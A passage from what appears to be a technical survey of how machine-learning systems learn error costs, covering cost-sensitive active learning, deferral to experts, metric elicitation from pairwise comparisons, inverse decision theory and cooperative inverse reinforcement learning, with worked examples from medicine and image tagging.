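The last bound is proportional to 1/τ², so it is of little use when one error is far worse than the rest. In the photo-tagging example with invented costs, the two lowest expected losses were 1.75 and 1.92, and the worst error had a cost of 1,000. COAL needs costs between 0 and 1, so every cost is divided by 1,000 and the gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.00017. 1/τ² is then about 35 million, compared with 100 for a gap of 0.1. The query threshold has the same problem. At the ten-thousandth case, COAL does not query a cost whose range is narrower than 0.01, or 10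 in the original units, although mistaking a dog for a gorilla has a cost of only 1.

*Nonparametric active learning for cost-sensitive classification* (Ndjia Njike and Siebert, 2023) drops COAL's assumption that some predictor in the family is exactly right, and assumes only that similar cases have similar costs. Its algorithm divides the space of cases into cells. It picks the most uncertain cell, queries costs at the cell's centre, discards labels that can't have the lowest cost, and splits the cell when further answers stop helping.

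Suppose there are two features, costs change smoothly, and small gaps are rare with α = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, passive learning needs about 10,000 cases to get within 0.01 of the lowest expected cost, and this algorithm needs about 1,000. With ten features the saving is still tenfold, but passive learning needs about a trillion cases and this algorithm about 100 billion. Ndjia Njike and Siebert also prove that no active learner can improve on the passive rate if a large enough share of cases have two labels tied for the lowest expected cost. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) finds a similar dependence for a learner that asks experts for the right action. Its bound on the number of queries rises with the number of rounds on which the choice is close.

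Close cases are also where a classifier might reasonably abstain. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin, 2021) proved that, for queries about labels, abstaining can restore the exponential saving without a low-noise assumption, even if an abstention costs only slightly less than a random guess. This holds whenever the saving is possible on data that some classifier in the family fits perfectly. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (Zhu, 2022) gave the first computationally efficient algorithm of this kind, which abstains only when the two labels are almost equally likely. Neither result covers queries about costs.

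### COAL's experiments

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested COAL on two collections of ImageNet photographs (38,000 in 20 classes and 71,000 in 40 classes) and on 781,000 Reuters texts with 103 topics. Each collection arranges its labels in a tree. The cost of a wrong label was its distance from the right one in that tree, so confusing two closely related classes had a lower cost than confusing distant ones. When COAL queried a cost, the program computed this distance instead of asking a person.

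COAL matched the test cost of passive learning with 8 to 32 times fewer queries. On the Reuters texts and the larger ImageNet set, it used 16 times fewer queries than passive learning and reached a lower test cost. The reduction in cases inspected was smaller, between 2 and 16 times, because COAL asked about only a few labels per case but asked about at least one in most cases.

On Reuters, COAL also queried as much as passive learning for roughly the first 256,000 queries, because each text contains few of the 47,000 features and a new feature makes the cost range as wide as possible. At ten seconds per answer, a person would have worked for about 700 hours before COAL saved any effort.

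Two simpler query rules did much worse than COAL. One queried either every label or none, and the other queried every label with a wide cost range, even if that label could not have the lowest cost. On ImageNet, both barely improved on passive learning. On Reuters, the all-or-none rule helped slightly and the range-only rule hardly at all. COAL's advantage therefore comes from applying both of its conditions to each label separately.

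The proofs don't explain these savings, because their constants are so conservative that, with 6,000 features, the analysed version of COAL would process tens of millions of images before it dropped a single predictor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the constants with a setting that controls how readily COAL queries the expert. They also chose each method's learning rate by its performance on the test data, so the exact savings might not carry over to new data.

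A second set of experiments used COAL for structured prediction, in which a program makes a series of linked decisions. COAL labelled the words of a sentence one by one, either with parts of speech or with the kinds of names they belong to. To find the cost of a label, the training program tries it, labels the rest of the sentence and measures the total error. Each of these trials is called a roll-out, and a 24-word sentence with 45 possible labels per word needs 1,080 of them. COAL needed a quarter as many roll-outs as passive learning to reach similar accuracy on names in Wikipedia text. The reduction was smaller on a second collection of names and almost zero on parts of speech.

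Structured prediction suits COAL well because the "expert" is a slow computation whose answers are correct by definition. Each avoided query therefore saves computing time, and no person has to judge how bad an error is.

### One number for two uncertainties

COAL predicts the expected cost of giving label j to case x. If there is a fixed cost matrix, this is the expected loss R(j | x). COAL learns this number directly, without separating the probabilities from the costs. Its cost range for a label may be wide because the true class is unclear, the harm of the error is unclear, or both.

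Suppose two doctors consider sending a patient home without an X-ray, and both put the expected cost at 0.9 times that of an unnecessary X-ray. One thinks there is a 10% chance of pneumonia and that a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary X-ray. The other thinks the chance is 30% and a missed case is three times as bad. COAL would record the same answer from both. If a blood test then raised the chance of pneumonia to 50%, the first doctor's expected cost would be 4.5 and the second's 1.5. An algorithm given each doctor's cost ratio could calculate these new costs, but COAL would have to query the doctors again.

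In the ImageNet tests, all the uncertainty was about labels. Anyone with the tree could work out all 40 costs for a photo from its true class, so one label would have supplied every cost COAL could query for it. The dataset contains 2.8 million costs, one for each pair of image and label, but they all come from a 40-class matrix with zeros on the diagonal and 1,560 other entries. The experiments show that COAL can learn expected costs from fewer queries, but they don't test whether it can find out what people consider harmful.

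Some methods try to learn the cost matrix itself, either by asking an expert which kind of error is worse or by asking people to compare whole classifiers. An answer about which error is worse applies to every example with the same two classes, and the expert can give it without seeing a photo. COAL can ask only about examples it is given. Google's training collection had too few photos of Black people, so COAL might have had few chances to ask about the error that mattered most, whereas a designer could have said how bad that error was before anyone collected any images.

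COAL has the advantage when the cost of the same error varies from case to case. In fraud detection, an example Ndjia Njike and Siebert use, a bank may lose a large sum by approving a fraudulent payment but loses only the fee by refusing a legitimate one. A missed fraud of $20 costs far less than one of $20,000, so no single entry in a cost matrix fits both. A predictor that takes the payment amount as input can learn how the cost varies with it.

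### Budgeted multiple-expert deferral

A system that defers cases also has to learn the expected cost of handing a case to each expert. Standard training for the deferral loss queries every expert about every training example. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) query at most one expert per example.

Each request is called a cost query, but the true label is already known, and the algorithm pays an expert for a prediction to see whether it is right. In the experiments, a wrong prediction had a cost of 1 and a right one had a cost of 0. The algorithm therefore learns which expert tends to be correct on which cases, not how bad different errors are.

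The main version starts with its own trained classifier, which it treats as one of the experts. It keeps a set of routing rules, each of which assigns examples to experts. For each training example, it picks one expert at random and checks how much the remaining rules disagree about sending the example to that expert. It is more likely to query the expert when the rules disagree more. It then drops the rules that fit the answers clearly worse than the best rule does.

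Because the algorithm asks about some examples more often than others, it weights each answer by one over the probability of asking for it. For example, if it picks one of ten experts uniformly at random and queries that expert with a 20% chance, the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the answer gets a weight of 50. This weighting keeps the estimated loss of each rule correct on average.

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that the final rule's surrogate loss approaches that of the best rule in the set. If some rule has a surrogate loss of zero, their bound on the number of queries grows as √T over T examples, or as log T in a sharper version of the proof. Otherwise, the bound includes a term proportional to T. The proof also assumes that at least one expert is right on every example, which would be hard to guarantee for difficult medical scans.

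The experiments used ten public datasets and simulated one expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed at random on the others. The new method was about as accurate as full querying. It made 35% to 40% as many queries on two-class data and less than 30% as many on data with more classes.

Most of that saving comes from querying at most one expert per example. With two experts, this limit alone cuts queries to 50%, so 35% to 40% means the algorithm still queried an expert on 70% to 80% of examples. With 26 experts, as in the "letter" dataset, the limit alone cuts queries to under 4%. DeSalvo and colleagues compared their method only with full querying. A baseline that queries one random expert about every example would have shown how much choosing queries carefully adds.

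Querying such a large share of examples also suggests that the √T result doesn't apply here. The logistic surrogate loss can't reach zero on an example that two experts both get right, and in the two-class tests both experts were right about half the time.

### Paying for answers while in use

Newer algorithms learn which experts to ask while the system is handling real cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers a setting where experts come and go and their accuracy can drift. After each case, the system finds out only whether the label it used (its own or the chosen expert's) was right and, if it deferred, what the consultation cost.

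Dang and colleagues prove that total excess loss over T cases grows at most as T^(2/3), or as √T under a further condition. The first bound also grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of labels plus experts. With ten labels and five experts, N^(3/2) is about 58. If the other constants are 1, the bound then allows an average excess loss of nearly 0.6 per case after a million cases, where a mistake has a loss of 1.

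The algorithm occasionally picks a label or expert at random to learn about options it would not otherwise choose. That is acceptable when all mistakes are equally bad, but a photo app that learned this way would sometimes tag a person as a "gorilla".

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* that an inaccurate expert can still be worth querying. Suppose a weather model's forecasts are three degrees too high on average, with a variance of 1 around that bias. Its mean squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. If the system's own forecast has a mean squared error of 5 and the weather model charges a fee of 2, using the raw forecast gives a total loss of 10 + 2 = 12, which is worse than 5. Subtracting three degrees from the forecast reduces the total to 1 + 2 = 3, which is better than 5.

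The system has to buy forecasts before it can learn the correction. Early results therefore make the weather model look worse than it could be, and if the system stops buying, it never finds out how good the model could be. Montreuil and colleagues bound the total error due to unfinished corrections, and their algorithm allows for this error when deciding whether to buy. Its expected excess cost over the best choice of expert and correction within their model then grows only slightly faster than √T. On four streams of test data, the algorithm had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

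This works because the true temperature becomes known after every forecast. An expert who consistently understates how bad an error is can't be corrected in the same way, since no later measurement reveals the true cost.

### What simulated experts leave out

Stored and computed answers are convenient for testing algorithms because they arrive instantly, never change and are equally reliable on easy and hard cases. The tests of COAL and budgeted deferral used them, as did *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which simulated teams of nine experts. For each expert, the researchers drew an average cost of errors at random and adjusted the expert's behaviour to match.

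*A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) reviews about 60 active-learning strategies that drop the assumption of a single annotator who knows everything and never tires. Real annotators make mistakes, disagree, get tired, refuse hard questions and take longer over some cases than others. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025), which lets an algorithm choose among several kinds of question, assumes perfect experts but acknowledges that this assumption can fail.

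COAL's proofs allow noisy answers, as long as they are right on average for each kind of case, but not an expert who is consistently wrong. If a person always states half the true cost of one kind of error, COAL will learn half the true cost, and further queries to the same person won't reveal the problem. COAL also asks mostly about labels with similar costs, which people may find the hardest to judge. Ndjia Njike and Siebert's algorithm asks about the same point many times and averages the answers. A person who hears the same question again will probably repeat the first answer, in which case the average is no more accurate than that answer.

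A middle way is to build simulated annotators from human data. *Beyond Labels* (2026) does this for questions that ask people to rank or select examples instead of labelling them one at a time. It also models how long people take to answer, so that the algorithm can seek the most information per unit of effort. In simulations, this reduced the number of interactions by up to 85% compared with ordinary labelling. These annotators reproduce how people compare examples, so a similar simulation for cost queries would need data on how people judge the harm of errors.

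Data about costs would be harder to check than labels. Researchers can measure an annotator's accuracy on labels by including cases with known answers, and when two annotators label the same case differently, at least one is usually wrong. But two people who disagree about how much worse one error is than another may both be reporting their own values correctly. Herde and colleagues' formal objective avoids this problem by taking the cost matrix as given, so annotators supply only information about the cases.

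## Learning costs from people's comparisons and past decisions

If an algorithm takes the cost matrix as given, someone has to supply it, but people find it hard to put numbers on how bad errors are. Metric elicitation recovers a person's loss function from their comparisons of classifiers, and inverse decision theory recovers it from decisions they have already made.

### Comparing two classifiers

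*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) introduced metric elicitation. Its example is a doctor who needs a classifier for diagnosing cancer. The doctor has a sense of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm, but may be unable to put a number on it. People are often inaccurate when they score things on an absolute scale, so the doctor only has to say which of two classifiers they prefer.

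The doctor judges each classifier by its confusion matrix, which gives the shares of patients who are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. The share of patients with cancer doesn't depend on the classifier, so the shares of missed cancers (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives) determine the other two. The basic method assumes a linear metric, which means the doctor's loss is C_FN times the share of missed cancers plus C_FP times the share of false alarms.

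Each cost ratio has one best probability threshold, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), so the ratio can be worked out from the threshold whose results the doctor likes best. The doctor's loss falls as the threshold rises towards this value, then rises once the threshold passes it. If the doctor prefers a threshold of 0.25 to one of 0.5, the best threshold must be below 0.5. A binary search can use such answers to rule out half of the remaining range at a time.

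### Three rounds of the search

Suppose a hospital has test results for 1,000 patients, half of whom have cancer, and the classifier's calibrated probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctor behaves as though a missed cancer is six times as bad as a false alarm, but has never stated that ratio. The best threshold is then 1/7, about 0.143. The doctor sees the two middle columns of this table, and the algorithm has no access to the last one.

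| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Doctor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 2 | 439 | 451 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 383 | 431 |
| 0.1875 | 18 | 330 | 438 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 281 | 467 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 875 |

In each round, the algorithm divides the remaining range into quarters and asks about the thresholds at the dividing points:

1. The range is 0 to 1. The doctor prefers 0.25 to 0.5, so the range becomes 0 to 0.5.
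2. The doctor prefers 0.125 to 0.25, so the range becomes 0 to 0.25.
3. The doctor prefers 0.125 to both 0.0625 and 0.1875. The best threshold must lie between those two, so the range becomes 0.0625 to 0.1875.

Four answers show that the doctor considers a missed cancer between 4.3 and 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The published version asks for four comparisons in every round. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, notes that three are enough, and a person who never contradicts themselves needs to answer only two. The extra comparisons can expose inconsistent answers.

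### Query count and wrong answers

Each round halves the range, so the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the width at which the search stops. Five rounds narrow the range to about 0.03, and ten to about 0.001. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

A narrow range of thresholds can correspond to a wide range of cost ratios. After five rounds, a range centred on 0.36 puts the ratio between 1.7 and 1.9, but a range of the same width centred on 0.03 puts it between 20 and 63. If one error is 1,000 times as bad as the other, the best threshold is about 0.001, and people have to compare almost identical classifiers to find it. In the invented hospital, thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0011 differ by one false alarm in 10,000 patients and one missed cancer in 10 million. Few people could have a reliable preference between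 them.

The method's guarantee holds even though the person may answer wrongly when the two classifiers' values differ by less than a fixed amount, provided they always answer correctly otherwise. The loss is nearly flat around the best threshold, so the error in the recovered threshold grows with the square root of that amount. To halve the error, the person would have to distinguish differences a quarter as large.

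In the third round above, the doctor might fail to tell a loss of 431 from one of 438 and choose 0.1875 over 0.125. The range would then be 0.125 to 0.25, which still includes the right answer. A mistake in the first round does more damage. If the doctor misreads a chart and chooses 0.5 over 0.25, the search permanently discards every threshold below 0.25, so the recovered ratio can't exceed 3. The guarantee assumes the doctor won't make this mistake, because the two losses, 467 and 875, are far apart. But people do make careless mistakes, and a program could protect against them by repeating the early questions.

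### Ten people and a cancer classifier

The 2019 paper tested the search on computed answers. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the first test with people. Hiranandani's thesis and a later paper on quadratic metrics report the same study, so the three publications together cover only ten people.

The subjects were 25 to 28 years old. Four were in graduate school, three had master's degrees and three had doctorates. Five knew nothing about machine learning, three were beginners and two were at an intermediate level. Five had no knowledge of healthcare, two had some and three didn't answer that question. Nobody reported working in healthcare, so we can't infer from the study how practising doctors would answer.

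The researchers trained a simple model on half of a public dataset of 699 breast tumours and used the other half to calculate the confusion matrix at each threshold. During a video call, each subject compared pairs of confusion matrices, drawn as flow charts and bar charts of 100 patients, by answering the question "Which computer system would you prefer your doctor to use?" The search stopped once the range was narrower than 0.05. The program then showed fifteen more random pairs without telling the subjects the search was over, and the researchers checked how often the recovered metric predicted the subject's choice.

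The metrics predicted 136 of the 150 choices, or 91%. The agreement for individual subjects ranged from 73% to 100%, and it was at least 87% for nine of the ten. The recovered weights imply these cost ratios:

| Subjects | Recovered threshold | Missed cancer compared with a false alarm | Agreement on the fifteen checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 31 times as bad | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 times as bad | 87%, 93%, 93% |
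| 3 | 0.141 | 6.1 times as bad | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 0.328 | 2.0 times as bad | 73% |
| 1 | 0.359 | 1.8 times as bad | 87% |

Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for the agreement. One baseline would be to always choose the classifier that misses fewer cancers. Hiranandani describes the check pairs as random points within a circle on a graph of true positives against true negatives. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, this rule agrees with a metric with a ratio of 7 on about 95% of pairs. A metric that treats both errors as equally bad would agree with the ratio-of-7 metric on about 80%. The fifteen checks could therefore detect a subject who cared equally about both errors, but they could barely distinguish a ratio of 7 from one of 31 or from a refusal to accept any missed cancer. In interviews, most subjects said they preferred the system with fewer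 missed cancers, although some also weighed the false alarms.

The interviews give better evidence for the method's premise. Every subject said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two charts was easier than naming a ratio. The researchers also noticed that subjects took longer to compare similar classifiers, which fits the assumption that mistakes happen mainly on close comparisons. However, they did not time the answers or measure the mistakes.

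Several subjects wanted to know more about the consequences of each error, including the stage of the cancer, the side effects of treatment, and the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm. Without this information, they had to guess, so two people with the same values could give different answers if one imagined a second scan and the other imagined unnecessary surgery. The recovered ratio therefore reflects both a person's values and their beliefs about what will happen next. Ali and colleagues recommend describing the consequences better, which would help separate the two.

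### More classes and other kinds of cost

With k classes, the simplest version learns one weight per class for labelling it correctly, which takes on the order of k · log(1/ε) comparisons. It treats all wrong labels for a class as equally bad. Learning a separate weight for every kind of error takes on the order of k² comparisons, which is impractical for thousands of classes.

*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to metrics that include squares and products of error rates. A squared term can represent the preferences of someone who minds a large gap between two groups' error rates much more than a small one. The algorithm uses the linear method to estimate the metric's slope at several points, then combines the slopes.

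The researchers tested this on simulated people with quadratic preferences. They used each recovered metric to rank 80 real classifiers, then compared that ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical. On census data, a linear metric with a weight for every kind of error scored 0.77. A quadratic metric that used only each class's rate of correct labels scored 0.96 with a similar number of queries. This suggests that a metric's shape can matter as much as how many kinds of error it distinguishes, but the simulated preferences were themselves quadratic, which favours the quadratic method.

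People also choose classifiers for reasons other than accuracy. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds attributes such as price and speed to the metric. Its algorithm fixes the weight of accuracy on the first class, then runs a separate binary search to find the relative weight of each remaining attribute. For example, the user might have to choose between a slower classifier that makes fewer mistakes and a faster one that makes more.

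With two classes and two other attributes, the search used 120 queries, and with three of each it used 200. It recovered the true weights to two decimal places both times. A program gave all the answers. For a busy doctor, 120 comparisons would be a lot to ask. The test data also followed an invented formula for how much accuracy a classifier loses by being faster or cheaper. The algorithm as written doesn't apply if users can only compare classifiers that exist.

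The method also fails if an attribute's value isn't linear. Bhateja and colleagues give the example of the length of a chatbot's answers. Longer answers may be clearer up to a point, but beyond that they become tiresome, so no single weight on length fits.

### Inferring costs from past decisions

Sometimes nobody is available to answer questions, but there are records of what people decided. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analyse how to recover a loss function from such records. Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat each patient for a heart attack.

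Since only the ratio of the two error costs matters, Laidlaw and Russell rescale the costs to add to 1. A false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, so a false negative is (1 − c) / c times as bad as a false positive. A doctor who minimises expected loss switches from "don't treat" to "treat" when the probability of a heart attack reaches c.

Suppose the doctor sends home every patient whose chance of a heart attack is 9% or less, treats everyone whose chance is 12% or more, and has seen nobody in between. The doctor's threshold for treatment lies between 9% and 12%, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack between 7.3 and 10.1 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Seeing the doctor's decision for a patient at 10% or 11% would narrow this range, but a decision for a patient at 60% would not, because every ratio in the range implies treating that patient.

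An algorithm can't learn the ratio from clear-cut decisions. If a perfectly accurate test shows that a traveller doesn't have a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine them, however much they fear an outbreak. But if the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how bad it is to release a sick person compared with confining a healthy one. When every probability is 0 or 1, any value of c between 0 and 1 fits the decisions equally well. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can then identify c reliably, however many decisions it observes.

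This reverses the usual view that uncertainty makes preferences harder to learn. Here, uncertainty about the label is what exposes the person's costs.

### How many decisions are needed

The number of decisions needed depends on how many cases fall near the switch, c. Laidlaw and Russell describe this with a density, p_c. At least a share p_c · ε of all cases must lie within a small distance ε of c on each side. If p_c is 1, for example, at least 1% of cases have a probability within one percentage point above c, and at least another 1% within one point below it.

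To locate c within ε, it is enough to see one case in each of these two strips. The chance that m independent cases all miss one strip is at most (1 − p_c · ε)^m, which is below e^(−m · p_c · ε). Allowing for both strips, the estimate is within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

They also prove that, in general, no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor. For a fixed δ, the number required is therefore Θ(1/(p_c · ε)). The table gives the number of decisions that guarantees 95% confidence.

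| Density near the switch (p_c) | To locate c within 0.05 | To locate c within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 369 |
| 0.1 | 738 | 3,689 |
| 0.01 | 7,378 | 36,889 |

Metric elicitation learns much more from each answer than an observer learns from each record, because it chooses its questions. Making its range ten times narrower takes three or four more rounds, while an observer needs ten times as many records. However, a hospital may already have those records, and reading them takes none of the doctor's time.

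### Deciders who ignore evidence

The calculation so far assumes that the doctor uses all the evidence correctly. Suppose a busy doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. One patient has a 40% chance of a heart attack based on the full record, which includes a heart tracing, but only an 8% chance based on those two readings. The doctor treats patients whose chance is at least 10%, and so sends this one home. An observer who assumes that the doctor used the full record would infer that c is above 0.4, meaning that the doctor considers a missed heart attack less than 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The doctor actually considers it nine times as bad, but sent the patient home because of the neglected evidence.

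Laidlaw and Russell analyse two models of imperfect decision-makers. In the simpler model, the observer knows how the person's decision rules are restricted, for example, that the doctor uses only those two readings. The observer can then recalculate every patient's probability from the readings alone and look for the switch as before. The same formula gives the number of decisions needed, with p_c now calculated from the new probabilities.

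In the harder model, the observer doesn't know which evidence the person uses and must infer it from the same decisions. The bound on the number of decisions includes a term that grows with 1/ε², so at ε = 0.01 that term is 10,000, compared with 100 in the earlier bound. The bound also grows with the complexity of the rules the person might be using. The proof also requires that if the person's rule looks almost the same as a rule based on different evidence, the two kinds of rule stay similar at other cost ratios. Without this condition, two explanations with quite different costs could fit the same records.

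Neither model covers every mistake. A doctor who uses all the evidence but consistently believes the odds of a heart attack are twice what they are will make the same decisions as an accurate doctor who considers a missed heart attack twice as bad. More records of the same kind can't distinguish the two, but asking the doctor to estimate some patients' chances might. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if an observer knows only that someone's decisions are close to the best possible, even infinitely many decisions may not identify the costs. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), which infers people's preferences from how they gather evidence before deciding, notes that more than one explanation almost always fits the observed behaviour.

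Laidlaw and Russell suggest testing decisions for unfair treatment by estimating c separately for each group. If a doctor treats insured patients at a 5% chance of a heart attack but uninsured patients only at 15%, the implied cost ratios are 19 and 5.7. The doctor may care less about uninsured patients, or may underestimate their risk, perhaps because their medical records are shorter. Either would harm these patients, but better risk estimates would correct only the underestimation.

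### Cervical screening and bail

Laidlaw and Russell's analysis is theoretical, but Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) had already applied inverse decision theory to medical data on cervical cancer screening in *Inverse Decision Theory*. The group's conference abstract, *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, explains that the method puts bounds on the relative costs behind a medical decision, which researchers can use to compare treatment strategies.

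In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, Davies, Cox and colleagues used data from two groups of patients. One group came for a routine Pap smear, a test of cells from the cervix. Doctors had referred the other group for a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, because of a positive smear. The data included each patient's results on both tests and whether disease was present.

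Data like these give only bounds on the cost ratio because a few yes-or-no tests produce only a few different probabilities. Suppose disease is present in 20% of patients with a positive smear and 2% of those with a negative one. Following up only positive smears makes sense for any c between 0.02 and 0.2, so missing a case could be from 4 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. More patients with the same two results would not narrow this range, but a second test would if some combinations of results gave probabilities between 0.02 and 0.2.

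Such an analysis may also reflect a policy more than the views of any one doctor. If every clinic follows the same guideline, the clinics' decisions show which costs would justify the guideline, but the doctors who follow it may disagree with those costs.

Judges make many bail decisions under uncertainty, and detaining someone who would have returned to court is quite a different error from releasing someone who doesn't return. These features suit inverse decision theory, but nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come back. An observer has to estimate the missing outcomes, perhaps from released defendants who look similar on paper. If the judge noticed something in court that isn't in the file, those estimates will be wrong, and so will the inferred costs. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how outcomes relate to the evidence, and concede that this is rarely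 true in practice.

### Asking or observing

When people answer questions about hypothetical classifiers, they may not choose as they would at work. Laidlaw and Russell cite the description-experience gap, the finding that people choose differently when they read about risks than when they learn about them from experience. Someone reading a chart that shows eight missed cancers might treat that number quite differently from a doctor who has had to tell a patient about a missed cancer. The doctor's choices at work are not necessarily a better guide to what matters, because one vivid case can also distort them.

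Observed decisions have real consequences for the people who make them, but they also reflect pressures that a designer may not want to copy. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may order an X-ray for anyone with a 2% chance of pneumonia, which implies a ratio of 49. Part of that ratio reflects the cost to the doctor, not the patient. Laidlaw and Russell warn that systems learning from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism. They also assume that people minimise expected loss, which behavioural economists have long disputed.

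A designer can use an expert's answers to help interpret past decisions, and can also check the answers against those decisions. If a doctor's charts imply a ratio of 7 but the same doctor's treatment records imply 30, a designer who has both sources can see the discrepancy and ask why. The doctor may be overestimating patients' risk, or the charts may have left out an important consequence.

For rare and extreme errors, there may be no past decisions to observe. For example, nobody has a record of people deciding, hundreds of times, whether to put the tag "gorilla" on a picture that might show a person. Metric elicitation would struggle too, because people would have to compare classifiers that differ by a handful of errors in millions of photos. Russell proposed asking directly which error is worse, which is far easier to answer but doesn't show how much worse it is.

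### How much people disagree

Both methods recover one person's costs, and people's costs can differ widely. The highest ratio among the ten subjects in the cancer study was about 17 times the lowest. Only two subjects had thresholds low enough to flag a tumour with a 10% chance of being malignant, while eight had thresholds low enough to flag one with a 20% chance.

Averaging the ten answers gives different thresholds depending on which cost is fixed, as in the X-ray example. The threshold is 8.7% if a false alarm always costs 1, and 16.9% if a missed cancer always costs 1.

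Experts disagreed in a survey at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's software alerts engineers when it detects a code change that affects performance. In *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla*, Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues (2026) compared the current detection method with alternatives and asked Mozilla's staff what they wanted from it. The twelve people who replied had an average of 11.9 years in software engineering.

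They were split on whether a reliable system should minimise false and missed alerts equally. When asked about each error separately, eleven of the twelve agreed that missed alerts should have priority because of their effect on users. They divided evenly on whether false alerts should have priority because of the effort of checking them. Some therefore probably agreed with both.

The wording may explain part of this, because each of the separate questions included a reason to agree and the question about equal treatment did not. Most respondents had also just attended a presentation showing that the current method is right in 99.2% of its alerts but misses about 42% of the changes it should detect. Besbes and colleagues suggest that the presentation may have anchored the answers on the system's known weakness.

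Part of the disagreement may also come from treating all missed slowdowns as the same kind of error. One engineer wrote that missing a major slowdown is serious, but that missing a tiny one may be better than spending a lot of time on false alerts. False alerts also vary in how long they take to investigate, and one took an engineer about four working days. Two engineers with the same values could give opposite answers if one was thinking of large slowdowns and the other of small ones. A cost that depends on the size of the slowdown would fit their views better than a single ratio.

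Survey respondents said how far they agreed with statements, which doesn't show how many false alerts they would accept to avoid one missed alert. But they also rated several detection systems, much as in metric elicitation. Their favourite raised an alert when at least three of six statistical methods agreed, and they rated a version that required four lower. Per 100 real changes, the favourite catches about eight more than the stricter version and raises about eight more false alerts. These figures are rough because the published rates are averages over many performance tests. The preference implies only that respondents considered a missed alert at least about as bad as a false one. They could have made the same choice whether they considered the two errors equally bad or a missed alert ten times worse. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have had to offer a system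 that catches a few more changes but raises many more false alerts.

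## Agents that hold a distribution over what the user wants

Unlike a classifier, which gives one label per case, an assistant that cooks a meal or helps build a house takes many actions, often with the user present. It can watch what the user does, ask a question partway through, or act and see whether the user objects. Researchers usually model this as an assistance game. The off-switch game is a small example with a single decision, but in the general version both sides can make any number of moves.

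### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot in a shared environment. At each step, both see the current state s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior distribution over it. Both try to maximize total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it, although neither is rewarded separately for doing so.

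The robot's current distribution over θ is called its belief. After each human action, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ · P(a_H | s, θ)

The last factor is the user model, which gives the probability that a person who wants θ would act this way, and so determines how strong the action is as evidence for θ. Suppose a robot thinks a guest is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the guest fills the kettle. If 90% of people who want tea would do this and 60% of those who want coffee would, the probability of tea rises only to 60%. If just 10% of those who want coffee would do it, the probability of tea rises to 90%.

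Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and its current belief. This turns the game into a planning problem for one agent, but such problems are still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the complexity by an exponential factor and removes the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

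### Why people teach instead of just doing the task

In one of the 2016 paper's examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot's prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Without any evidence, the robot should make 50 of each, because that is worth 50, while 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average. Now suppose the person makes two staples, and the robot's user model implies that people do this only if θ is below 1/3. The robot's belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, so it makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. It can act on the mean because it will learn nothing more before the game ends.

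A person with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot might then make 90 staples, worth only 45.9 to this person. If they make one of each instead, their own work is worth 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. They lose 0.02 on their own work but gain 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

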